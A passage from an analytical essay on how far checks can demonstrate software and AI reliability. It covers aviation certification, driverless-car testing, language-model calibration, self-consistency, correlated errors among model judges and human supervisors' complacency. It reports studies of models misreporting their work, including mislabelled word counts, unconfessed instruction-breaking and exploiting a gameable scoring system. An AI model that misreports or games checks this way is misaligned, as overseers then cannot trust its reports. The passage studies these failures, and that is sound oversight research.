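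A developer's track record might justify such a belief. If a development method has succeeded on all $n$ previous projects, an assessor with no other information should expect it to succeed on the next with probability $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten successes in ten projects, the chance of failure is still one in twelve, even assuming that the new project resembles the old ones. Combining a good track record with a test without failures helps, but Littlewood and Strigini don't expect it to close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

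*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) looks back at its authors' earlier paper, which other writers often cited for a fixed limit on the reliability that can be demonstrated, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. The 2011 paper denies that its authors ever proposed such a limit and says a single limit for all systems would be absurd. What engineers can demonstrate depends on the system, the evidence they can collect about it and what they know about similar systems. By 2011, faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible. Once a test is long enough, the main doubts are whether the simulation is faithful and whether the program that checks the results is correct.

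According to Littlewood, the main protection software at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, about 100,000 lines of code, was originally required to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. Expert assessors agreed that the evidence from tests, code analysis and the developers' working methods supported a claim of only one failure in 1,000 demands. A reassessment of the whole plant's safety then found that this lower reliability was enough. The station also had a much simpler, hard-wired backup.

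### Numbers for small programs

In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers should estimate software reliability wherever they can, because leaving it out distorts other decisions. He gives the example of a system that fails if component C fails, or if a program and its mechanical backup both fail. C fails with probability 10⁻⁵ and the backup with probability 10⁻². If engineers treat the program as practically perfect, C looks like the weak point. But if they can justify a failure probability of only 10⁻² for the program, and failures are independent, the program and its backup both fail with probability 10⁻⁴, which is ten times the probability that C fails. An estimate accurate to within a factor of ten would be enough to show engineers where to spend money.

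Some programs are also small enough to test on every possible input. Ashmore's test system ran 320 cases a second on each processor core. A program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no values has about 134 million possible inputs. At that speed, a 32-core machine could test them all in under four hours. If the program keeps no memory between runs, testing every input removes any doubt about the mix of inputs. The method still depends on a correct specification, as Ashmore acknowledges.

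### Proof and the probability of perfection

Engineers can also prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. Littlewood and Strigini object that a proof can contain mistakes, and that it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones.

Daniels and Tudor reply that automated proof has become practical since 1993. They cite a trial in which the experimenters planted 48 errors in six pieces of automotive software. Human reviewers, a commercial tool and a proof-based tool from D-RisQ, where Tudor works, each found all 48. The D-RisQ tool also found an error that nobody had planted, and took 60 to 80 per cent less time. Since all three methods found every planted error, the trial is mainly evidence about speed.

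In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini argue that proofs and careful development are evidence that a program has no faults at all, and not evidence for any particular failure rate. Such evidence can be worth a lot in combination with a test. Suppose engineers believe with probability $\theta$ that a program is perfect, and it has run for $T$ hours without failing. If it isn't perfect, the worst case is a failure rate of about $1/T$. A much higher rate would probably have shown up already, and a lower one would do less harm. The chance that the program fails in the next hour is then at most about

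$$\frac{1-\theta}{\theta}\cdot\frac{1}{eT}.$$

With $\theta = 0.9$ and 100,000 failure-free hours, this is about four in ten million. An assessor with no prior view would have to say one in 100,000, about 25 times more. The 0.9 is hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini complain that nobody collects figures on how often "proved" properties turn out to be false.

### Certification by process and aviation's record

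Aviation regulators accept software based on how its developers worked. The industry standard DO-178C, like its predecessor DO-178B, sets objectives for development and checking but doesn't specify a failure rate, because its drafters did not trust the available methods for estimating one. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini objected that regulators required a very low probability of failure but accepted evidence that couldn't demonstrate it. The US National Academies also caution that even an organisation with the best process can produce seriously flawed software.

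Daniels and Tudor answer that in nearly 30 years, no airliner carrying passengers has been destroyed because software developed to these standards failed to meet its requirements. Littlewood also accepts that the safety records of recent aircraft have borne out the claims made for them beforehand. But he argues that achieving high reliability is different from knowing in advance that a system will be reliable, and he cites the loss of an Ariane 5 rocket as a case where equally competent engineers were wrong.

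The record is impressive, but it doesn't establish a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour for any one program. If all 27,012 commercial jets that Daniels and Tudor count flew 3,000 hours a year with the same unchanged software, they would need 37 years to accumulate three billion hours, and they actually carry many different programs and versions. The record also leaves out upsets that the aircraft survived and accidents in which the software met unsafe requirements. Daniels and Tudor put the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in the latter group and regard requirements as the weak link. Under the definition in Avižienis and colleagues, these accidents were failures too.

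In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer, who works in science and technology studies at the University of Bristol, offers an explanation of how airliners became so reliable without anyone being able to prove it in advance. He describes a "march of nines". To go from one failure in 10,000 hours to one in 100,000, engineers have to anticipate events ten times as rare, and each further step makes it more likely that their tests and models have missed something. He calls the resulting accidents "rational accidents" because they come from beliefs that were reasonable but wrong.

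In his account, manufacturers calculated and tested what they could, then spent decades investigating crashes and near misses to find what their models had left out. They also kept much the same basic design and delayed or gave up attractive new materials and technologies, so that lessons from one aircraft still applied to the next. Flying became far safer. In a review of a book on airline safety, Downer estimates that the 1929 accident rate would mean more than 7,000 fatal crashes a year at modern levels of traffic.

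It is hard to separate the effect of this learning from that of better engines, materials and analysis, and Downer considers formal analysis and oversight vital. Still, his account explains why the record is a poor guide for other industries. *Rational Accidents* treats airliners as the one technology that has demonstrably reached a reliability that ought to be impossible. A crash is also very hard to overlook. The benefit agency's wrong refusals produce no visible event to investigate, so the agency could operate for decades and learn little from them.

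### Driverless miles and updated models

A learned component, such as the software that recognises pedestrians in a driverless car, gets its behaviour from training on data. Nobody can write a complete specification of what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, so there is little against which to prove the software correct. Demonstrating its reliability therefore depends more on evidence from operation.

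The same rule applies to miles driven without a death as to hours run without a failure. Human drivers cause roughly one death per 100 million miles. *Certified Control* (2021) cites an estimate by RAND, a US research organisation, that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that they kill fewer people than human drivers. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) gives a figure of about 844 million miles to show a death rate half that of human drivers, including a safety factor that doubles the distance.

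In 2021, Waymo, a driverless-car company, claimed to have driven 20 million miles, though fleets have driven much further since. Human drivers would cause an average of 0.2 deaths over that distance, so they would cause none about 82 per cent of the time. A record of no deaths over 20 million miles is therefore almost no evidence that a fleet is safer than human drivers. The same distance provides much better evidence about common events. If human drivers have a certain kind of minor crash once every million miles, they would average 20 such crashes over 20 million miles, and a fleet that was no better would have only about a one in a hundred chance of having ten or fewer.

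Fewer minor crashes don't guarantee fewer deaths, because the causes may differ. A car might avoid nearly every bump in a car park and still fail to recognise someone lying in the road. Crash rates should also be compared with those of human drivers on similar roads in similar weather. Even then, they leave out cases where the car fails to detect a pedestrian who happens to step back in time.

Prior evidence can also reduce the number of test miles needed here. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) uses conservative Bayesian inference, which gives credit for engineers' existing grounds for confidence and assumes the worst about everything else. In its example, 69 million miles without a death support the same claim as RAND's 275 million. Most of that advantage depends on there being no deaths. A later version, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems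 from Operational Testing* (2020), supposes that the cars kill people at a rate of about 43 deaths per five billion miles. At that rate, every method it compares needs a prohibitive number of miles.

All these figures assume that the software stays the same. Suppose 1,000 cars each drive 50,000 miles a year. They would need five and a half years to cover 275 million miles, but if the developer updates the model every three months, each version covers only 12.5 million. Driving that distance without a death supports, on its own, only the claim that the rate is no more than 24 deaths per 100 million miles.

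The miles that earlier versions drove are still some evidence of the current version's safety, though it is hard to say how much. After a small change to ordinary software, engineers can sometimes show that the rest of the program is unaffected, but retraining can alter a model's response to any input, including those it used to handle well. If one update in 50 makes the car more dangerous in a way that the developer's tests miss, after four updates the developer can be only about 92 per cent sure that none of them did. Aircraft manufacturers kept their evidence relevant by changing designs slowly, but a developer who did the same would have to leave known faults in the model for longer.

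## Can AI models detect their own errors or each other's?

A developer who can't show in advance that an updated model rarely fails might settle for one that flags its own wrong answers. To signal possible errors, a language model can state how confident it is, answer the same question repeatedly or review its own work. A second model can also review that work.

Suppose the benefit agency replaces its income program with a language model that reads the guidance and wage records and decides each claim. The guidance still says to add up the paydays, so the model refuses the weekly earner in a month with five paydays. Its arithmetic is correct and it has followed its instructions. A check can stop this refusal only if the mistake changes what the check measures.

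### Stated confidence

The easiest check is to ask the model how likely its answer is to be right. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 80 per cent of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence are correct.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six developers on questions whose evidence was buried in other material. Of 167 wrong answers, the models gave 120 (72 per cent) a confidence of about 80 or more out of 100, and only 15 a confidence below 50. Sending every answer below 80 to a person would have caught 28 per cent of the errors. In the highest confidence band, OpenAI's models gave an average confidence of about 98 but were right about 82 per cent of the time, while the confidence of Anthropic's models was much closer to their accuracy.

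Newer models have improved in this respect, though unevenly. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), the correlation between stated confidence and the actual chance of being right averaged 0.94 for five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and 0.48 for the other models. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) gave 15 models 200 questions and scored each model by the average squared gap between its confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Two models scored better than the human tester, but several scored worse than a calibrated guesser. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better than older ones.

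Part of the problem is how a model converts its internal estimate of its accuracy into a stated confidence. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model's internal activity contains a well-calibrated estimate of its accuracy, but that its stated confidence is almost unrelated to that estimate. Adjusting the activity to make the stated confidence match the estimate improved calibration four- to sevenfold. Training can also help. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), almost all of a model's errors came with a confidence above 0.5 before calibration training, but after training the model was mostly uncertain when it was wrong.

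Good calibration doesn't identify the wrong answers. A model that is right 82 per cent of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 82 per cent is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which answers to check. And if a model has learned or received a wrong rule, as in the weekly earner's refusal, its high confidence can be reasonable because every step after the rule is correct.

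### Agreement among repeated samples

A language model chooses each word partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. A self-consistency check collects several answers and takes the most common one. If the answers vary widely, the model is probably guessing. But if every answer contains the same error, they all agree and the check misses it.

To see how common such errors are, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 questions from finance exams and a set of financial calculations. They asked each question in its original form and in variants, such as rewordings, translations and versions with the options reordered. They counted a set of answers as consistent if it scored at least 0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical answers.

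| | Consistent, so accepted | Inconsistent, so flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 19,579 | 1,577 |
| Wrong | 1,213 | 801 |

In the terms used for hardware checks, the coverage is 40 per cent, since the check flags 801 of 2,014 errors. Two out of three flags are false alarms. The check is still worth something, because it reduces the error rate from 8.7 per cent overall to 5.8 per cent among the accepted answers while holding back only a tenth of them. Raising the threshold hardly helps. Even if the agency accepted only perfectly consistent answers, about 58 per cent of the errors would get through. (The 23,170 observations come from only 800 questions, so these percentages are less certain than the large counts suggest.)

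*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) reports that errors repeated in every sample stay as common or become more common as models get larger. All four types of error detector it tested performed poorly on these errors. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, quotes the result for a detector that measures how much the meaning varies between samples. When a model's wrong answers varied, the detector rated a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one 88 per cent of the time. When the wrong answers were all the same, it did so 46 per cent of the time, slightly worse than chance.

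Althoubi also measured what reasoning does to this check. Qwen3, an open model, can run with its reasoning switched on or off, so he could compare a model with itself. He collected eight answers to each problem and calculated the chance that two wrong ones would match,

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of wrong answers and $n_a$ the number that give the particular wrong answer $a$. If six answers are wrong, four of them 2,000 and two of them 1,900, then $C = (4 \times 3 + 2 \times 1)/(6 \times 5) = 0.47$.

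Reasoning increased $C$ in all ten comparisons, which covered two model sizes and five sets of problems. For the larger model on a set of 500 mathematics problems, $C$ rose from 0.30 to 0.49. The errors a reasoning model still makes are therefore harder to detect by asking again. But reasoning also made errors rarer. The share of problems on which the model got fewer than half of its answers right fell on average from 37 to 14 per cent.

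Althoubi tried seven ways of combining agreement with confidence by giving more weight to confident answers, using eight models and five sets of problems. None reliably beat a plain majority vote. One measure of confidence was the probability that the model assigned to the words of its answer. A high probability pointed to a right answer when reasoning was off, but to a wrong one when reasoning was on.

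### A second pass over the answer

Asking a model to criticise and revise its own answer was popular early on, but the results were soon disappointing. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) dates the approach to Self-Refine and Reflexion, two methods from 2023. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) summarizes experiments in which models couldn't correct their own reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes replaced right answers with wrong ones. It also cites a review by Kamoi and colleagues, who found no successful self-correction by prompting alone, except on tasks unusually well suited to it.

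Those failures had two possible explanations. The model might not know enough to recognise the error, or it might know enough and not use it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated the two by planting the same error in two places. In one condition the error appeared in the user's message, and in the other it appeared in the model's own unfinished answer. The blind spot is the share of the correction rate that disappears when the error seems to be the model's own:

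$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{right final answer} \mid \text{error in own answer})}{P(\text{right final answer} \mid \text{error in user's message})}.$$

Across 14 open non-reasoning models, the blind spot averaged 64.5 per cent. These models often had the knowledge to correct an error but didn't apply it to their own text. Models' confidence is similarly biased. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models gave some wrong answers almost no confidence when the user had supplied them, but up to 60 per cent when the same answers appeared as their own.

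Tsui traces the blind spot to training. Ordinary chat models learn from example answers that contain almost no corrections, because people prefer polished text. Adding "Wait" after the planted error reduced the blind spot by 89 per cent on average. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-32B recovered from planted errors in its own answer 4.5 per cent of the time, or 79 per cent when "Wait" was added. With reasoning on, it recovered 89 per cent of the time. Reasoning models generally had little or no blind spot, since their training material contains many corrections. The early conclusion that models can't correct themselves is therefore out of date for errors they can recognise.

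But planted errors are probably easier to recognise than natural ones. Tsui also took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as someone else's work. The models caught between 4.3 and 10.8 per cent, so they had the knowledge to catch at least that many. They missed the rest even when the work wasn't presented as their own. *Cross-Context Review* proposes reviewing each answer in a fresh session, where it no longer appears to be the model's own. That should remove the blind spot, but a reviewer that reads the same guidance will still make the mistake of adding up the paydays.

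### Declining to answer

A model that abstains when it is unsure is fail-silent, and a caseworker decides the claim instead. How sure it should be depends on the costs. If a wrong decision costs the agency and the claimant $k$ times as much as sending the claim to a caseworker, the model should decide only when its chance of being right is above

$$1 - \frac{1}{k}.$$

If a wrong refusal is ten times as bad as passing a claim on, the model should decide a claim only when it is at least 90 per cent likely to be right. A model that reports 98 per cent confidence but is right 82 per cent of the time will decide claims that it should have passed on.

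Abstention relies on a threshold for confidence or agreement, so it misses the errors that those signals miss. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) shows how much the benefit varies. Participants in a graduate course had models answer each of a set of difficult science questions 50 times. The most common answer from GPT-4.1 was wrong on 52 per cent of the questions. If the model had abstained whenever fewer than 80 per cent of its answers agreed, it would have skipped 23 per cent of the questions and still been wrong on 48 per cent of the rest. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini, instructed to reason step by step, would have skipped 41 per cent and reduced its error rate from 42 to 28 per cent.

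The participants didn't record the exact versions of the two models, both from 2025, but Ding got a similar result for GPT-4.1 when he repeated a small part of the test with a known version. The comparison suggests that abstention depends less on a model's capability than on how widely the agreement among its repeated answers varies. GPT-4.1's answers nearly always matched, so their agreement did little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

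Training can also encourage models to guess when they are unsure. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, a guess can raise the score but never lower it. According to OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), some training data reward a confident guess more than an admission of uncertainty.

### Unfamiliar inputs

Another kind of check tests whether the input resembles the model's training data, without evaluating the answer. It may compare the model's internal activity on the new input with its activity on known examples, and raise an alarm if the two differ greatly. A claim written in a language missing from the training data, or a scan of the wrong form, would probably trigger the alarm.

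A check for unfamiliar inputs matters because the other signals become less reliable on such material. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper that argues for a different type of model, cites evidence that a model's assessment of its own accuracy gets worse when the data change. The check could at least warn the agency not to rely on the model's confidence.

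But it can't detect an error on a familiar input, and the weekly earner's claim looks like thousands of others. An input can also seem familiar but require a different answer. For example, adding "not" to a question changes it very little by most measures of distance. When Zhang and colleagues inverted the meaning of a question, the models sometimes gave the same answer, possibly because they had failed to register the inversion.

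### Trained confessions

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking, one of its reasoning models, to produce a "confession" after its answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate model scores the confession only for honesty. This score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so reporting a mistake doesn't reduce the model's reward.

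In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, but some of the counts were wrong, so a reader who trusted the labels would have missed the failure. In its confession, the model listed the requirement and reported that the letter had not met it.

Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4 per cent of cases. This seems to be a share of all answers, not of failures, so the share of failures left unconfessed depends on how often the model broke its instructions. That share would be about 9 per cent if the model broke them in half of its answers, and 44 per cent if it did so in a tenth. In a separate experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a scoring system that the model could exploit, and the model eventually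 confessed to nearly all of its failures.

These results are promising for cases where a model has cut a corner and has some record of doing so. OpenAI describes the work as a small-scale proof of concept, and reports that almost all the misses came from ambiguous instructions or from mistakes that the model hadn't recognised. In a confession, the model reports what it has recognised about its own work. For the weekly earner, it would list the instruction to add up the paydays and correctly report following it.

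### Asking another model

If a model can't recognise its own error, another model might. Two models from different companies have different training data and designs, but as with separately written programs, the value of comparing them depends on how often both get the same question wrong.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models on the first leaderboard both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On the second, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models made more similar errors if they came from the same company or shared a basic design, and so did pairs of accurate models, even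 from different companies.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that allows for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time, with independent errors, will both be right or both be wrong on 82 per cent of questions ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$). The measure therefore counts only agreement beyond chance:

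$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{observed}} - c_{\text{chance}}}{1 - c_{\text{chance}}}.$$

If the two models are both right or both wrong on 91 per cent of questions, $\kappa$ is $(0.91-0.82)/(1-0.82) = 0.5$. Goel and colleagues use a version that also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives each option. By this measure, more capable models made more similar mistakes.

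Similarity also distorts the marks models give each other. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One Qwen model rated a smaller Qwen model as 71 per cent correct and a Llama model as 67 per cent, although on a multiple-choice version of the test the Llama model scored 51 per cent and the smaller Qwen model 41. Kim and colleagues explain that this can happen without favouritism, because a judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is judging marks the wrong answer as right.

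### How many votes is a panel worth?

A developer can ask many models to vote, but correlated errors limit how much information the extra votes add. Let each judge's error be 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, with variance $v$, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the errors of any two judges. The average error of $n$ judges then has variance

$$\frac{v}{n}\,[1+(n-1)\rho].$$

The average of $m$ independent judges has variance $v/m$. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that would be just as informative:

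$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

Nine judges with a correlation of $\rho = 0.5$ are equivalent to $9/(1+8\times0.5) = 1.8$ independent ones. Adding more judges can't raise that number above $1/\rho$, which here is 2.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation between the errors of nine models from seven companies. The models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine votes equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and its best member 71.8 per cent. On a second set of sentences, the best member was right 84 per cent of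 the time and the panel 78 per cent, but nobody could have identified that member without knowing the right answers.

Disagreement among the models still helped to identify likely errors. All nine gave the same answer on 319 items and were right on 290 of them. If the agency accepted only unanimous decisions, its error rate would fall from 28 per cent to 9 per cent, but people would have to decide the remaining two-thirds of cases. People often disagree on Kohli's items too, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings.

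Newer models are more accurate, and their remaining errors overlap more. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better response in each of 400 pairs from a standard test. Each model was right on between 91 and 93 per cent of the pairs. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three votes were worth 1.41 independent votes. Five smaller open models were right on 66 per cent of the pairs on average, but their errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the leading models.

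These figures allow a rough comparison of possible second judges. Suppose a leading model makes 1,000 decisions and gets 80 of them wrong.

| Second judge | Errors exposed by disagreement | Errors that both make | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% accurate, independent errors | 74 | 6 | 74 |
| 92% accurate, correlation 0.56 | 32 | 48 | 32 |
| 66% accurate, correlation 0.07 | 44 | 36 | 304 |

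Another leading model would expose 40 per cent of the errors, compared with 92 per cent if the two models' errors were independent. The weaker model would expose slightly more, but with almost ten times as many false alarms, so someone would have to settle about 350 disagreements to find 44 errors.

Mixed panels have the same trade-off. When Hossain and colleagues combined five small models with six leading ones, including three from Google, the panel's effective number of votes was 3.83. It was right on 91.5 per cent of the pairs, compared with 93.3 per cent for the panel of three. On a second test, about the safety of responses, the mixed panel scored 71 per cent and the panel of three scored 68. The effective number of votes measures how much information the votes contain, and a majority vote may not use that information well.

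Models may share errors because some questions are hard for everyone, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model of separately written programs. But when Kohli estimated each item's difficulty from how much people disagreed about it, difficulty explained only about 7 per cent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of nine independent judges, or 13.5 per cent when the items were divided more finely by difficulty. The items the models get wrong are therefore often not the ones people disagree about. Similar training data and methods are a plausible cause of the shared errors, though none of these studies proves it.

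Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were both consistently wrong on 159 of 4,264 shared items. If the models had failed independently, about 45 shared errors of any kind would be expected. Repeating the questions or comparing the two models' consistency would not have flagged the 159 items for review.

### Are silent failures inevitable?

The preprint *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* draws the much stronger conclusion that silent failures are the inevitable result of 22 properties of language-based agents, such as the ambiguity of language and the loss of information when one agent passes a message to another. It also proposes a law under which disorder grows exponentially, $S(t) = S_0 e^{\alpha t}$. The author works for a company in Shanghai, and the evidence comes from the company's own trials and production system.

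The preprint usefully reports how often a pipeline's records still matched the true state after a given number of steps. The figures are 100 per cent after one step, 87 after two, 74 after three, 52 after five and 24 after ten. A loss of 15 per cent at each step after the first would give 85, 72, 52 and 23, so ordinary compounding explains the decline well. The proportion of wrong records grows more slowly as it rises and can't exceed 100 per cent, whereas exponential growth has no upper limit.

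Two of the preprint's arguments don't support the conclusion. The preprint notes that in every observed case, the failing component had reported itself as working. This is nearly true by definition, since a component that reported its own failure would not have failed silently. Bugs also commonly recur under identical conditions, as the one in the agency's original program did in every month with five paydays, so the preprint is wrong to argue that failures that recur this way can't come from implementation bugs.

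The preprint limits its claim of inevitability to systems without "external deterministic constraints", meaning fixed rules that ordinary software enforces from outside the model. In its trials of agents using the same data at once, up to 98 per cent of operations corrupted the data without protection, and none did in any of the nine scenarios when a fixed protocol controlled access. These results are better evidence for external checks than for a law of disorder.

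### Checking by proof or execution

Checking works far better when something other than a model's judgement can settle whether an answer is right. In the case of OpenAI's letter, a short program can count the words in each sentence, and its count doesn't depend on how confident the model was or whether it noticed its mistake. Similarly, a developer can run a model's code and compare the output with known results.

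A formal proof gives a stronger guarantee for some problems. The model writes each step in a precise language, and a small program called a proof checker checks whether the step follows from the rules of logic. If the checker is sound, it rejects every invalid proof, so a model that fails many times can still be useful if it produces one valid proof.

External tests also help to explain why newer models correct themselves more often. Tsui notes that reinforcement learning on problems with known answers rewards a model for noticing and correcting its mistakes. In one set of training examples written by reasoning models, the median answer contained 170 expressions such as "Wait" or "However", compared with none in most of the ordinary sets. The model keeps some of the benefit of being tested during training when it later works on problems that nobody can check.

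A test that covers only some cases leaves gaps, and repeated attempts can find them. Suppose a model writes a correct program with probability $p$ on each attempt, and the tests wrongly pass a faulty program with probability $e$. Among the programs that pass, the share of faulty ones is

$$\frac{(1-p)e}{p+(1-p)e}.$$

If a model writes a correct program with probability $p = 0.3$ and a faulty program passes the tests with probability $e = 0.02$, testing reduces the share of faulty programs from 70 per cent to 4.5 per cent. But on a problem that the model can't solve, every program that passes is faulty. If the model makes 50 independent attempts at such a problem, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or 64 per cent. A developer who lets a model try until the tests pass should therefore keep some tests back for a final check.

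Even a complete test or proof can show only that a program meets its specification. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification is missing the requirement that the output contain the same items as the input. The omissions reported in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* were of this general kind.

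The risk is greater when a model writes the specification or the tests as well as the program, because the same mistake can appear in both. A second model may well make it too. Test cases taken from claims that experienced caseworkers decided by hand would be more independent, provided the caseworkers worked out the average income themselves instead of following the guidance.

In the weekly earner's case, the agency could define monthly income as the total wages paid in the calendar month. A model could write a program that calculates income this way and prove that it does so for every possible wage record. The proof would be valid, but the program would still refuse her in every month with five paydays.

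## Do human supervisors catch what automatic checks miss?

Before the benefit agency automated its decisions, caseworkers worked out each claimant's income by hand. One of them is now the reviewer who signs off the weekly earner's refusal, and she no longer does the arithmetic. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper about process plants and flight decks, describes this kind of change in people's work. Designers who regard operators as unreliable automate as much as they can, and leave operators the tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate. The operators then mostly watch the system and take over when it goes wrong.

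Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner makes it swing around the target. Someone who ran the plant well for years but has since only watched it may perform like a beginner, and has to take over when something has already gone wrong and the plant needs better handling than usual. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never acquire those skills.

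An operator also needs to know what the plant is currently doing. According to Bainbridge, manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process. An operator responding to a sudden alarm doesn't have that time.

Bainbridge thought that part of supervising a computer was impossible. A computer often gets the job because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account. Nobody can then check in real time that it is following its rules, so the operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If human judgement wasn't good enough to make the decisions, it may not be good enough to recognise the bad ones.

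Human supervisors can miss errors for several reasons. Their attention declines over a long watch, they miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, and they check a machine less once they rely on it. Sometimes nothing they can see distinguishes a wrong output from a right one, so trying harder doesn't help.

### Long watches and rare errors

Bainbridge cites vigilance studies, beginning with Mackworth's in 1950, as evidence that even a highly motivated person can't effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Researchers have since observed the same decline in people who monitor computer networks for intruders, operate partly automated trains or oversee industrial processes. Making operators keep a log is a traditional remedy, but Bainbridge points out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

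She concluded that an automatic alarm, rather than a person, has to watch for unlikely events, and then asked who would notice if the alarm stopped working. In Wu's assistant system, the watchdog program was down for a week without anyone noticing.

Even a working alarm runs into difficulty when errors are rare. Suppose that a share $p = 0.001$ of the agency's decisions are wrong, and that an alarm flags 95 per cent of the wrong decisions ($c = 0.95$) and 2 per cent of the right ones ($f = 0.02$). The probability that a flagged decision is wrong is

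$$\frac{pc}{pc+(1-p)f} = \frac{0.00095}{0.00095+0.01998} \approx 0.045.$$

Fewer than 5 per cent of the alarms point to a real error. Of 50,000 claims a month, 50 are decided wrongly. The alarm flags 47 or 48 of these, along with 999 that were decided correctly. The reviewer opens about 22 files for each error she finds. At ten minutes a file, that takes roughly 174 hours a month, slightly more than a full-time job.

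A more sensitive alarm would barely raise the share of alarms that are real. If it caught every error, the share would be 4.8 per cent. Halving the false alarms would raise it to 8.7 per cent. For half of the alarms to be real, the alarm could flag only about one correct decision in 1,000. The share also depends on how common errors are. If one decision in ten were wrong, 84 per cent of the original alarm's warnings would be real.

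The reviewer therefore learns from experience to expect a false alarm. If she dismissed every alarm unread, she would be right 95 per cent of the time, and people who hear too many false alarms start to ignore the alarms or switch them off. Designers often cause this by setting an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the problem is.

The alarm is still useful to a reviewer who keeps opening the flagged files, because errors are 45 times as common among flagged decisions as among all decisions. But only about one unflagged decision in 20,000 is wrong. Each good automatic check leaves fewer undetected errors, and a reviewer who looks through thousands of correct decisions without finding an error tends to look less closely at the next one.

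In most experiments on human monitoring, errors are far more frequent than at the agency, because a participant can't sit through 20,000 cases. Participants probably catch a larger share of errors than they would in an ordinary month there.

### Relying on a machine that usually works

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly four half-hour sessions in a simulator. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored for malfunctions and missed some of them. The share of malfunctions the routine caught stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

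After about 20 minutes, the people with the constant routine were substantially worse at noticing the malfunctions it missed. When monitoring was their only task, they detected malfunctions very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. So they could see the malfunctions, but gave their attention to the tasks that seemed to need it. This doesn't refute the half-hour limit, because no session lasted longer than that. People apparently had a reason to keep checking a routine when its performance kept changing. The reviewer has no such reason, because the agency's system makes the same kind of mistake at the same low rate every month.

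In a 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with monitoring for attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and practice alone doesn't eliminate it. Kasneci and Kasneci hypothesize a related process in people's use of AI models, which they call calibration debt. People rely on a model more with each satisfactory answer, and serious failures may be too rare to correct this. They provide no measurements to support the hypothesis.

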